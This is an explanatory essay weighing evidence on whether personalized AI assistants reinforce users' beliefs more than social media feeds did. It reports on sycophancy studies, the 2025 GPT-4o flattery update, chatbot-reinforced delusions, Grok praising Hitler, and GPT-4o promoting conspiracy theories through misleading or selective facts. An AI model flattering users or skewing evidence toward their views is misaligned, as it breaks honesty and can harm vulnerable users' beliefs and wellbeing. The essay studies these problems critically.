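# Will personalized AI assistants deepen echo chambers more than social media did?

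## Echo chambers, social media and personalized assistants

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a product built on a large language model that answers and acts for a user in conversation. Companies increasingly personalize these products by fitting answers to each user, and some assistants carry details from earlier conversations into new ones. Many researchers worry that such assistants will mostly confirm what people already believe, as social media is widely thought to have done, and perhaps more thoroughly. Discussions of this worry often fail to separate three questions: what assistants say to people with different views, whether those answers change what anyone believes, and whether the change is larger than the one social media caused. Answering the third question requires some idea of how much social media changed people's beliefs.

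In an echo chamber, a person hears mostly views like their own and grows surer of them. Most measurements capture only exposure to those views, not the change in belief. The activist Eli Pariser coined the related term "filter bubble" for an echo chamber that ranking algorithms produce without any active choice by the user.

Polarization also has more than one meaning. Attitude extremity is how far a person's view lies from the midpoint of a scale. Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing political side, as distinct from disagreement about policy. Researchers often measure it by asking people how warmly they feel toward each party and taking the difference. A voter who moves from 5 to 7 in a year on a seven-point scale of support for stricter immigration rules has become more extreme, because her distance from the midpoint has grown from 1 to 3. If she gives her own party 70 degrees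 of warmth and the other party 40 in both years, her affective polarization stays at 30.

### What social media did

Echo chambers in the strict sense seem to be uncommon. *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a literature review from the Reuters Institute at Oxford, puts the share of the British public in partisan online news echo chambers at between 6 and 8 percent. It cites a 2020 survey of seven countries, which found that in most of them about 5 percent of people used only news sources leaning one way. The United States was the exception, at more than 10 percent. In all seven countries, many more people regularly read no online news at all. The review found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. Search engines and social media generally made people's news slightly more varied, and the echo chambers that did exist resulted more from the choices of a small, very partisan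 minority. This evidence dates mostly from 2021 or earlier, and it measures what people read rather than how sure they became of their views.

Exposure on a single platform looks more lopsided. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) examined what all active adult Facebook users in the United States saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4 percent of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7 percent from the opposing side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. But very little of this content was about politics.

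During the 2020 election campaign the same team, working with Facebook's owner Meta, cut the like-minded content that some users saw by about a third for three months. The experiment had 23,377 participants and produced no detectable change in any of eight measures of attitude, including ideological extremity and affective polarization. In a companion experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the ranking algorithm on Facebook and Instagram with a feed that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change.

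Two problems complicate the conclusion some readers drew from these results, that the algorithms were not to blame. First, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment, intended to make untrustworthy news less visible after the vote, so the comparison group was not using the ordinary algorithm. This objection bears mainly on what users saw, and only indirectly on what they came to think. Second, taking an algorithm away from people who have used it for years tests whether its effects wear off, so any lasting effects would be mistaken for no effect.

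*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on active American users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds the platform then offered. The algorithmic feed added posts from accounts the user did not follow and reordered the rest. The chronological feed showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. Participants were paid to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. X took no part in the research. Because 76 percent had started on the algorithmic feed and 24 percent on the chronological one, the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

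Switching on the algorithmic feed moved opinion to the right. Among the roughly 1,200 participants who began on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Taken together, their views on policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. (A standard deviation, or SD, is the usual spread of a measure across people, and it lets readers compare effects between studies that use different scales.) Partisanship and affective polarization, which concerns feelings about the other party, did not change detectably.

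Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because of the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organizations. Users who received it began to follow conservative activists, and they would still see posts from those accounts after turning it off. At the end of the experiment, even in a purely chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher for these users than for those who had never left the chronological setting. This may be why the Meta experiments found no effect.

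The explanation is plausible but unproven. People who choose a chronological feed differ from those who accept the default. The result held after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as age and education, but they could not rule out differences in temperament. The 4.7-point estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of 0.7 to 8.7 points. Outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) judged the work rigorous, but noted that seven weeks of data from one platform in one country cannot show what happens over years or elsewhere.

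The X result is also only partly evidence about echo chambers. An echo chamber should push each side further in its own direction, whereas X's algorithm showed more conservative content to Democrats and Republicans alike. But it promoted activists from the user's own side most strongly, and the shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, who were more receptive to the message. The 0.12 SD effect is best treated as a rough benchmark for how much a feed can shift political opinion in seven weeks. It also happens to be the size of effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out on Facebook, so they could have missed a somewhat smaller one. Not all social media experiments find effects near zero. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which people who left Facebook altogether became less polarized.

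Like-minded groups may form even without ranking algorithms. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small artificial platform with 500 simulated users. Each user was a language model playing a character based on a real respondent to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users could write posts about the news, repost and follow one another. Their timelines held five posts from accounts they followed and five popular posts from accounts they didn't. On average, about 92 of every 100 ties joined members of the same party (an E–I index of −0.84, on a scale from −1, where no ties cross party lines, to +1, where all do).

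Showing popular posts is a crude form of algorithmic ranking, so this first version still had some. But when Larooij and Törnberg showed the strangers' posts in chronological order instead, the clustering did not fall. Showing users more posts from the other party also had little effect. The most successful of six remedies, which favored posts showing empathy and reasoning, only brought the index to −0.74. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the clustering comes from a loop in which people repost what provokes them, reposts bring new followers to the accounts behind them, and those follows determine what people see next. Using a simpler model without language models, Törnberg (2025) found in *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* that algorithmic filtering could even keep mixed communities together.

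A simulation of this kind can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) also recommends simulation as an inexpensive way to compare several designs before trying any on people. But a simulation cannot show that real people cluster for the same reason, or how strongly they do. A language model asked to play a Republican may follow other Republicans simply because its training text describes Republicans that way. Larooij and Törnberg themselves warn that such models have built-in bias and are hard to check against real data. They also looked only at the network and its attention, not at whether anyone's opinions changed.

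### How an assistant differs from a feed

An assistant talking with one person does not have that loop, however strong it is, because the conversation offers no followers or reposts to win. A feed selects and orders what other people wrote, while an assistant writes the answer itself and can fit the choice of facts, the emphasis and the tone to a single reader. Strangers' outrage does not spread through a private conversation, but the user also does not come across a friend or relative who disagrees. The user's own question may already carry a point of view. An assistant may also remember the user, and this memory could be compared to the list of followed accounts on X, since both persist after they are created. This is only an analogy, and the X experiment cannot test it.

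Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, give an exact statement of what personalization changes. A language model produces text one piece at a time (a piece is roughly a word), and each piece comes from a probability that depends on the text so far:

*p*(next word | text so far)

In a personalized model the probability depends on the user as well:

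*p*(next word | text so far, user)

Two people who type the same question can then get different answers, even before chance plays any part.

There are several ways to personalize an assistant. The simplest is a fixed instruction, placed before every conversation, that describes the user or the kind of answer they want. Memory works similarly, but the system stores details from past chats, or looks them up in the user's files, and adds them to the text the model reads. Neither method changes the model itself. In training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers using one person's ratings of its answers. Kirk and colleagues expect the risks to depend on where the information comes from. A system that infers a user's traits from behavior is more likely to profile people and invade their privacy, while explicit ratings are more likely to amplify the preferences a person already has.

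In practice, users choose little of what an assistant remembers about them. The Columbia Journalism Review article *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of the entries without being asked. They included users' goals and beliefs as well as facts about them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in 2025 that some deleted memories could come back. On X, by contrast, users can see a list of the accounts they follow and remove any they regret following.

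Kirk and colleagues saw benefits in personalization as well as dangers. They expected it to save effort, to serve people whose dialects or disabilities the standard product handles badly, and to reduce the influence of one culture's assumptions. As an example of those assumptions, they cite WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that described a wedding in Western and largely American terms when asked what one looks like. An assistant tailored to its user could avoid that, and the user might gain a sense of control that people rarely have over a social media feed.

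They weighed this against risks including dependency, loss of privacy and what they call bias reinforcement. Language models already tend to agree with their users at the expense of accuracy, which is known as sycophancy, and a model fitted to one person's preferences could further narrow what that person hears. They argued that if this hardened enough people's biases, society would polarize. The first step of the argument concerns how the technology works, and researchers can test it by examining the models' answers. The second relies heavily on the analogy with social media, but the experiments on Facebook and X suggest that one-sided exposure there does not reliably polarize people. Assistants might still have that effect, but the analogy alone is weak support for it.

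Kirk and colleagues proposed three tiers of limits, in which no lower tier may override a higher one. The first is the law, which forbids, for instance, personalizing a model to produce incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own rules, and within those rules users might freely choose the length, style or reading level of answers. An assistant that endorses a user's lawful political opinions breaks no law, so under this scheme the company decides whether to allow it. Kirk and colleagues expected companies to differ on this. One might allow far-left or far-right versions of its model, while another might allow only centrist ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said that its product should start near the political center and that users should then be able to push it "pretty far", as CJR reported.

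Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) gave a much longer assessment in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, published by Google the same year. They warned that an assistant trying to meet its user's expectations may give biased or partial information, and so strengthen particular ideologies and damage political debate. Partial information is a subtler problem than falsehood, since every sentence could be true. They thought the danger was greater because people may come to trust an assistant as they trust someone they know, and stop checking what it tells them. But they also thought assistants might help people who disagree find common ground they had missed, a possibility that is not in Kirk and colleagues' list of risks.

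Both works are forecasts, written when OpenAI had only just added memory to ChatGPT. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledged that such forecasts are hard to check, because most AI evaluation covered the model alone and very little covered its users or the society they live in.

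## The case that assistants reinforce what users already believe

Sycophancy can reinforce what users already believe, because an assistant that agrees with everyone will give opposite answers to people with opposite views. At least part of this tendency seems to come from how developers train assistants.

### How training rewards agreement

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then tune it toward answers that people like. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the standard formula, the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

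*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(A) − *r*(B)]))

This is the logistic function, which gives a 50 percent chance when the rewards are equal and approaches 100 percent as A's lead grows. Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 60 percent of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. To match those choices, the reward model must score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

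Developers then adjust the assistant toward answers that score well, which can turn a mild preference into a strong tendency. They usually penalize the assistant for drifting from its earlier behavior, and a setting called β controls the strength of the penalty. In the standard version, full training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by exp(0.41/β). An assistant that initially agreed half the time would agree 60 percent of the time if β were 1, just as the raters do, and about 98 percent of the time if β were 0.1.

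How much real raters favor agreement is less clear. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, concluded in a 2024 paper that raters' preferences probably contributed to sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human ratings in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and found a weaker preference for agreement than this explanation suggests. In 40 to 70 percent of pairs, both answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59 percent of the time in two collections and 52 percent in the third.

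Raters' preference for agreeable answers was often strongest when agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right. When the user made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favored the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while annotators in Community Alignment, a project spanning five countries, slightly favored the less agreeable one. So a company's choice of raters matters, although rewarding even justified agreement could teach a model to agree in general.

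Besides human raters, another possible source of sycophancy is the written criteria that developers give to language models acting as judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write such criteria for values like supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The team then picked 20 values that seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and trained a small model on criteria for them and, for comparison, on opposite criteria. Emphasizing the values raised inappropriate agreement modestly, from 36.9 to 39.9 percent. Randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

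A friendly manner can have a similar side effect. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), researchers retrained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models were about 40 percent more likely to reinforce users' false beliefs. When asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina, a warm model might treat the story as an intriguing piece of history to explore with the user.

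### What agreement does to beliefs

None of this shows that agreement changes anyone's mind. Rathje, Ye and colleagues tested that in three experiments with 3,285 people (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025). Hedrih describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026). In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, a second with one instructed to question them, and a third with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats.

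The affirming chatbot made people more extreme, by 2.68 percentage points, and more certain, by 4.04 (Iyer, 2025, *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*). These are small changes after one short conversation. They are hard to compare with the 0.12 SD shift from X's feed, which came after seven weeks and uses a different unit. The chatbot without instructions did not make people significantly more extreme, so the result is better evidence of what deliberate flattery can do than of what GPT-4o did by default. The first version of the preprint also reports that the questioning chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points, but versions differ on this, so the reduction is less well established than the increase in extremity.

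The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of praise and facts separately. Some of the affirming and disagreeing chatbots supplied facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed. Among the chatbots that supplied facts, the affirming ones left people more extreme than the disagreeing ones did. Rathje and colleagues found no such difference among the chatbots that supplied none. Praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. An assistant could therefore push people further in their own direction through its choice of facts, even without praising them. Participants also judged the affirming chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased, so many users may not notice that they are hearing only one side.

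The effect on people's judgments of themselves can be larger. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal conflicts, not politics. They first tested 11 models, which affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, a figure that appears to be in percentage points. On everyday advice questions, people endorsed the asker's action 39 percent of the time and the models about 87 percent. The Decoder reports that every model was at least 38 points above the human rate. The models also took the writer's side in 51 percent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

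They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to a critical one, and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, so this is stronger evidence about real products than Rathje and colleagues' study, which instructed its chatbot to flatter users. But the experiment had no neutral chatbot, and the critical one disapproved of what participants had done, so criticism may have caused some of the one-point gap by lowering people's opinion of themselves.

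In a related experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but its flattery influenced them just as much. Making the tone warm or machine-like didn't change the effect on their judgments either. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which probably explains part of their influence.

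### How a careful reasoner can go wrong

Selected evidence can mislead someone who makes no mistake in weighing it. A user might start at even odds on a claim and get ten pieces of evidence for it from her assistant, each 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 for each piece. Her odds rise from 1:1 to about 58:1, so she is about 98 percent sure. That confidence is justified if the evidence is a fair sample. But if the assistant chose each piece to match her opinion, and could have found ten such pieces whether or not the claim was true, she should still be at even odds.

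In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) formally model this idea as a conversation. In each round, the user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief, so if she is 70 percent sure of something, she says it 70 percent of the time. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence and tells her about one. When it replies impartially, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. When it replies sycophantically, it makes whichever claim would most strengthen the opinion she just stated, true or not. The parameter π is the share of sycophantic replies. The user assumes every reply is impartial, updates her belief using Bayes' rule, and starts the next round with the new belief.

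Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate of sycophancy. They counted how often a user who began at even odds became at least 99 percent sure of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time when every reply was sycophantic. In that case, the opinion the user first voiced determined which way she went. Even when only 10 percent of replies were sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. At 80 percent, users who had all begun with the same belief polarized, with some becoming sure of the truth and others equally sure of the falsehood.

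Chandra and colleagues then tested two protections. The first let the chatbot choose which facts to present but not invent any. False certainty became less common but did not disappear. The second warned the user that the chatbot might be flattering her, so she estimated π during the conversation. This also helped a good deal, and she could recognize a heavily sycophantic chatbot. But at π between 0.1 and 0.5, she still ended up deluded more often than with an impartial chatbot. When they combined the two protections, some risk remained, and the truthful chatbot misled the informed user more often than one that could invent evidence. They suspect that flattery is harder to detect among true facts.

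In the model, flattery can be enough to produce false certainty, but the user has no other source of information and discusses the same question for 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues present their results as an upper limit on how well people could resist such a chatbot. That limit holds for someone who relies on the chatbot alone, but a less perfect reasoner who looks things up elsewhere could do better.

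*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) predicts mathematically that examples chosen to fit a user's guess will make the user surer of it without bringing users as a group any closer to the truth. Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people, who had to find the hidden rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence. A chatbot supplied the second and third sequences.

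Among participants who used OpenAI's default GPT-5.1, 5.9 percent found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the chatbot instead showed random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 percent found it and confidence fell by 56.8 points, because these sequences kept contradicting people's guesses. The default model's results were statistically equivalent to those of a chatbot instructed to give confirming examples. With a version instructed to praise participants, 11.8 percent found the rule, which was no worse than the default, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than compliments. This fits the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues.

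However, sycophancy may not explain GPT-5.1's responses. Batista and Griffiths note that a model may interpret a stated guess as a request to check it, and so offer examples that fit. The effect on the user is the same in either case. But the task was abstract and had no real stakes, and Batista and Griffiths say it is still unclear whether political beliefs would respond in the same way. Those beliefs are stronger to begin with, and people hear about them from many other sources.

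### Whether flattery pays

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on April 29, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A fuller statement on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but its standard tests looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like it, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. OpenAI said it would add one and treat such problems as a reason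 to block a launch.

Critics see a lasting incentive behind this episode. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to return to the chatbot. A company that tunes its product for ratings or repeat use would therefore push it toward flattery. Cheng and colleagues doubt the market will correct this and suggest that regulators require companies to test models for sycophancy before release.

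More recent evidence suggests that the incentive has limits. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a newer OpenAI model. Participants rated the version told to put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the two versions told to flatter significantly higher than the default. On one benchmark, the default agreed with users' stated views 72 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the accurate version and 90 percent for the most flattering one. Users may therefore punish a company for making its assistant more critical without rewarding it for adding flattery. That would explain why moderate sycophancy persists even though nobody would gain from another update as sycophantic as GPT-4o's.

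Companies' models also differ greatly in how sycophantic they are. On questions designed to draw out sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that 14 models, given no information about the user, agreed inappropriately between 0.2 and 48 percent of the time. Some Claude models were near the bottom of that range. Giving a model a profile of the user raised the rate for all 14, but by very different amounts. Differences this large suggest that user approval doesn't force every company toward flattery and that developers can reduce sycophancy substantially when they choose to, although this does little for people who use the most agreeable models.

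### Chatbot-fed delusions

The most serious cases involve people who came to believe outlandish things over long conversations. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering them but continued to spiral into delusion, much like some of the informed users in the simulations.

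The Human Line Project, which collects such cases, had documented almost 300 when Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper. Reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis which found that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs. This evidence comes from cases selected because something went wrong, so it cannot show how often that happens.

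The best available estimate of scale comes from OpenAI, which said in October 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be about 560,000 people. The figure doesn't measure how many delusions ChatGPT caused, because some of these people would have been ill anyway, and the chatbot may have challenged their beliefs, left them unchanged or made them worse.

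Skeptics reply that such cases are rare and mostly arise in very long conversations, so they reveal little about a person who asks a few questions about politics. Even rare cases can involve many people, however. As Sam Altman put it, "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." The skeptics' objection is fair against treating Torres as a typical user, but it is weaker against the mechanism. In the simulations, a small share of sycophantic replies was enough to raise the risk, although each simulation ran for 100 rounds on a single question.

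Skeptics also argue that lawsuits give companies a strong reason to prevent these harms, even if flattery raises their ratings. This is plausible for deaths and psychiatric crises, where families can point to an injury. But a user whose assistant makes her more certain of her views on immigration has no comparable injury to sue over, so companies face much less legal pressure to prevent ordinary reinforcement.

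## The case that assistants correct errors and draw opinion together

Sycophancy makes an assistant's answers vary with the user. Several writers argue that a stronger tendency makes answers more alike, because a few companies train their models on much the same text and offer them to everyone.

### Why answers might converge

In *Pro-social media* (2026), the journalist Dylan Matthews distinguishes media that make people's views of the world diverge from media that make them converge. The printing press made them diverge by spreading Protestant ideas and letting readers compare texts that contradicted one another. American television made them converge. In the mid-1960s, about 90 percent of the sets in use at dinner time showed one of three similar newscasts. Matthews groups social media with the printing press and, less confidently, AI assistants with television.

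His main example is Grok, the assistant Elon Musk's company xAI offers on X. In January 2026 an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good in her car, and Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) recounts that someone asked Grok whether video of the shooting supported this claim, and Grok's answer contradicted Musk. Matthews says that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave similar answers. He expects such agreement because the models are trained on very similar text and treat everyone much the same until a user supplies some context.

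The philosopher Dan Williams thinks social media moved influence from experts to the general public, and that language models are moving some of it back. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes him calling language models "a technocratising force". Part of his reasoning is that the companies have different commercial incentives. Social media companies sell attention, and a false post can hold attention as well as a true one. AI companies want to sell expert-level work to customers such as law firms, which won't pay for wrong summaries of cases.

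Vox doubts that a company could easily make its assistant accurate at work and partisan at home, and Grok's history gives that doubt some support. In July 2025, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days, according to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, it was praising Hitler, and the company had to undo many of the changes. Still, an assistant could be accurate about case law and flatter users about their politics. Vox concedes that a company losing the business market might turn to flattery to keep its consumers.

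In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times found that all the chatbots he tried nudged users away from the most extreme positions. Grok nudged them toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek nudged them toward the center-left. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines, which are overrepresented among people who post on social media. According to the news site Hvylya, each chatbot talked with simulated users about 61 topics from a large American election survey. Half of these users had no stated background, and half had a persona based on the beliefs of real Americans.

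No human being changed their mind in this test. The organizational scientist James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), objects that Burn-Murdoch calculated the change with a fixed formula:

new view = 0.8 × user's view + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

Suppose two users are at 1 and 9 on a ten-point scale and the chatbot answers 5 to both. The formula moves them to 1.8 and 8.2, which narrows the gap between them from 8 points to 6.4. If the chatbot instead shifts its answers toward each user's view, giving 3 to one and 7 to the other, the gap still narrows, to 7.2. The formula brings users together whenever the answers differ less than the users do. It cannot reproduce the rise in extremity that Rathje and colleagues observed, because an answer that matches a user's view exactly leaves that view unchanged.

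Rosen-Birch considers the 20 percent weight arbitrary. Burn-Murdoch based it on a study of political persuasion in *Science*, but the chatbots in that study had instructions to persuade. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the chatbots' most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate, which counts against the expectation that persuasion will favor experts.

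Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. This seems unfair, since the column says the result held even when the chatbots knew a user's politics. However, *AI Pandering* (2026) found evidence that assistants do pander. In its audit, simulated users with different political personas talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology, and the chatbots consistently adjusted to the politics they inferred. Both findings could be right, because answers can lean toward each user and still be closer together than the users' own views are.

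Most models are fairly reliable on plain matters of fact. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports a study of seven models in which a user kept repeating the same falsehood. The models affirmed it in 0.08 to 12.3 percent of their responses. So the case for convergence is stronger for questions with a checkable answer than for political opinion, and it depends on which assistant a person uses.

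### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that people don't ignore accurate answers from AI comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024). Psychologists had often assumed that conspiracy theories resist evidence because they meet emotional needs. Costello and colleagues suspected that believers had never heard a good answer to their own particular reasons.

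Researchers recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, and the model GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence. The person then rated their confidence in the sentence from 0 to 100. In the treatment group, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the person's reasons and rating and instructed it to argue against the theory. The person and the model exchanged messages for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group had a similar conversation about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

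In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 21 percent in the treatment group and 1 percent in the control group. In the second, it fell by 19 percent and 3 percent. Over a quarter of treated participants in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale, which meant they thought the theory more likely false than true. Costello and colleagues contacted that experiment's participants again after ten days and two months, and found no significant return of the belief. The conversations also slightly reduced belief in conspiracy theories they did not cover.

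The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview. A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from a sample of the conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra program, and the conversations did not significantly reduce their belief. This is some evidence that the method's effect depends on whether a claim is true, although the group was tiny.

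Relative to control, the effects were 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations (SD), many times the 0.12 SD shift from X's feed. This comparison favors the chatbot, partly because participants had to start in the upper half of the scale, which bunches scores together and can make a change look large in SDs. The conversation also targeted one belief, which people rated again minutes later, while the X study measured views on many issues after seven weeks.

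In February 2026 the study won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize, the annual award for the best paper in *Science*. Later that year the journal attached an expression of concern to it, a warning to readers while an investigation continues. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that a coding error had left stray rows in the published data and that the screening rules in the paper did not match those in the analysis. The researchers had reported these problems themselves, and said that a corrected analysis gave results in the same direction and of similar size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The exact figures may change, but the finding seems secure. ADL's *Short Dialogues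 with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports another lasting reduction in belief using the same approach.

In a November follow-up, *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 people to find out why the conversations work, removing possible causes one at a time. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. It made no clear difference to tell participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, to present the exchange as a debate, or to halve the length of the replies. Belief fell by 9 to 14 points in all of these versions. When the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, it told stories and appealed to feelings, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

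The second experiment, which used the newer GPT-5.2, compared a full conversation with a single message tailored to the person's reasons. The single message had about 79 percent of the conversation's effect. This suggests that a chatbot's patience and warmth matter less than Vox and others suppose, and that a person with the same evidence might do nearly as well. However, the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the total effect, so it could have missed smaller contributions from tone or trust. The instruction to avoid facts also removed several things at once, including sources and logical argument.

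### When the same method works in reverse

The chatbot in the 2024 study was instructed to argue against the user's belief. An everyday assistant has no such instruction, and its user may not ask for a counterargument. In one version of the follow-up, which was closer to ordinary use, the AI had to inform people rather than persuade them, and belief still fell by 11.6 points. But the AI still had to supply counterarguments and participants had to go through them, which may not happen when people ask an assistant for evidence that the moon landing was faked.

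The other limit is that a chatbot can use the same method to spread falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told the AI to argue either for or against it. The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, and the difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. Ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results. In both experiments, people judged the AI that promoted the theory more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it.

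The prompts in those experiments allowed the AI to lie. When the team instead told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall stayed at about 11. In 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, GPT-4o failed to, often arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, much like the truthful chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

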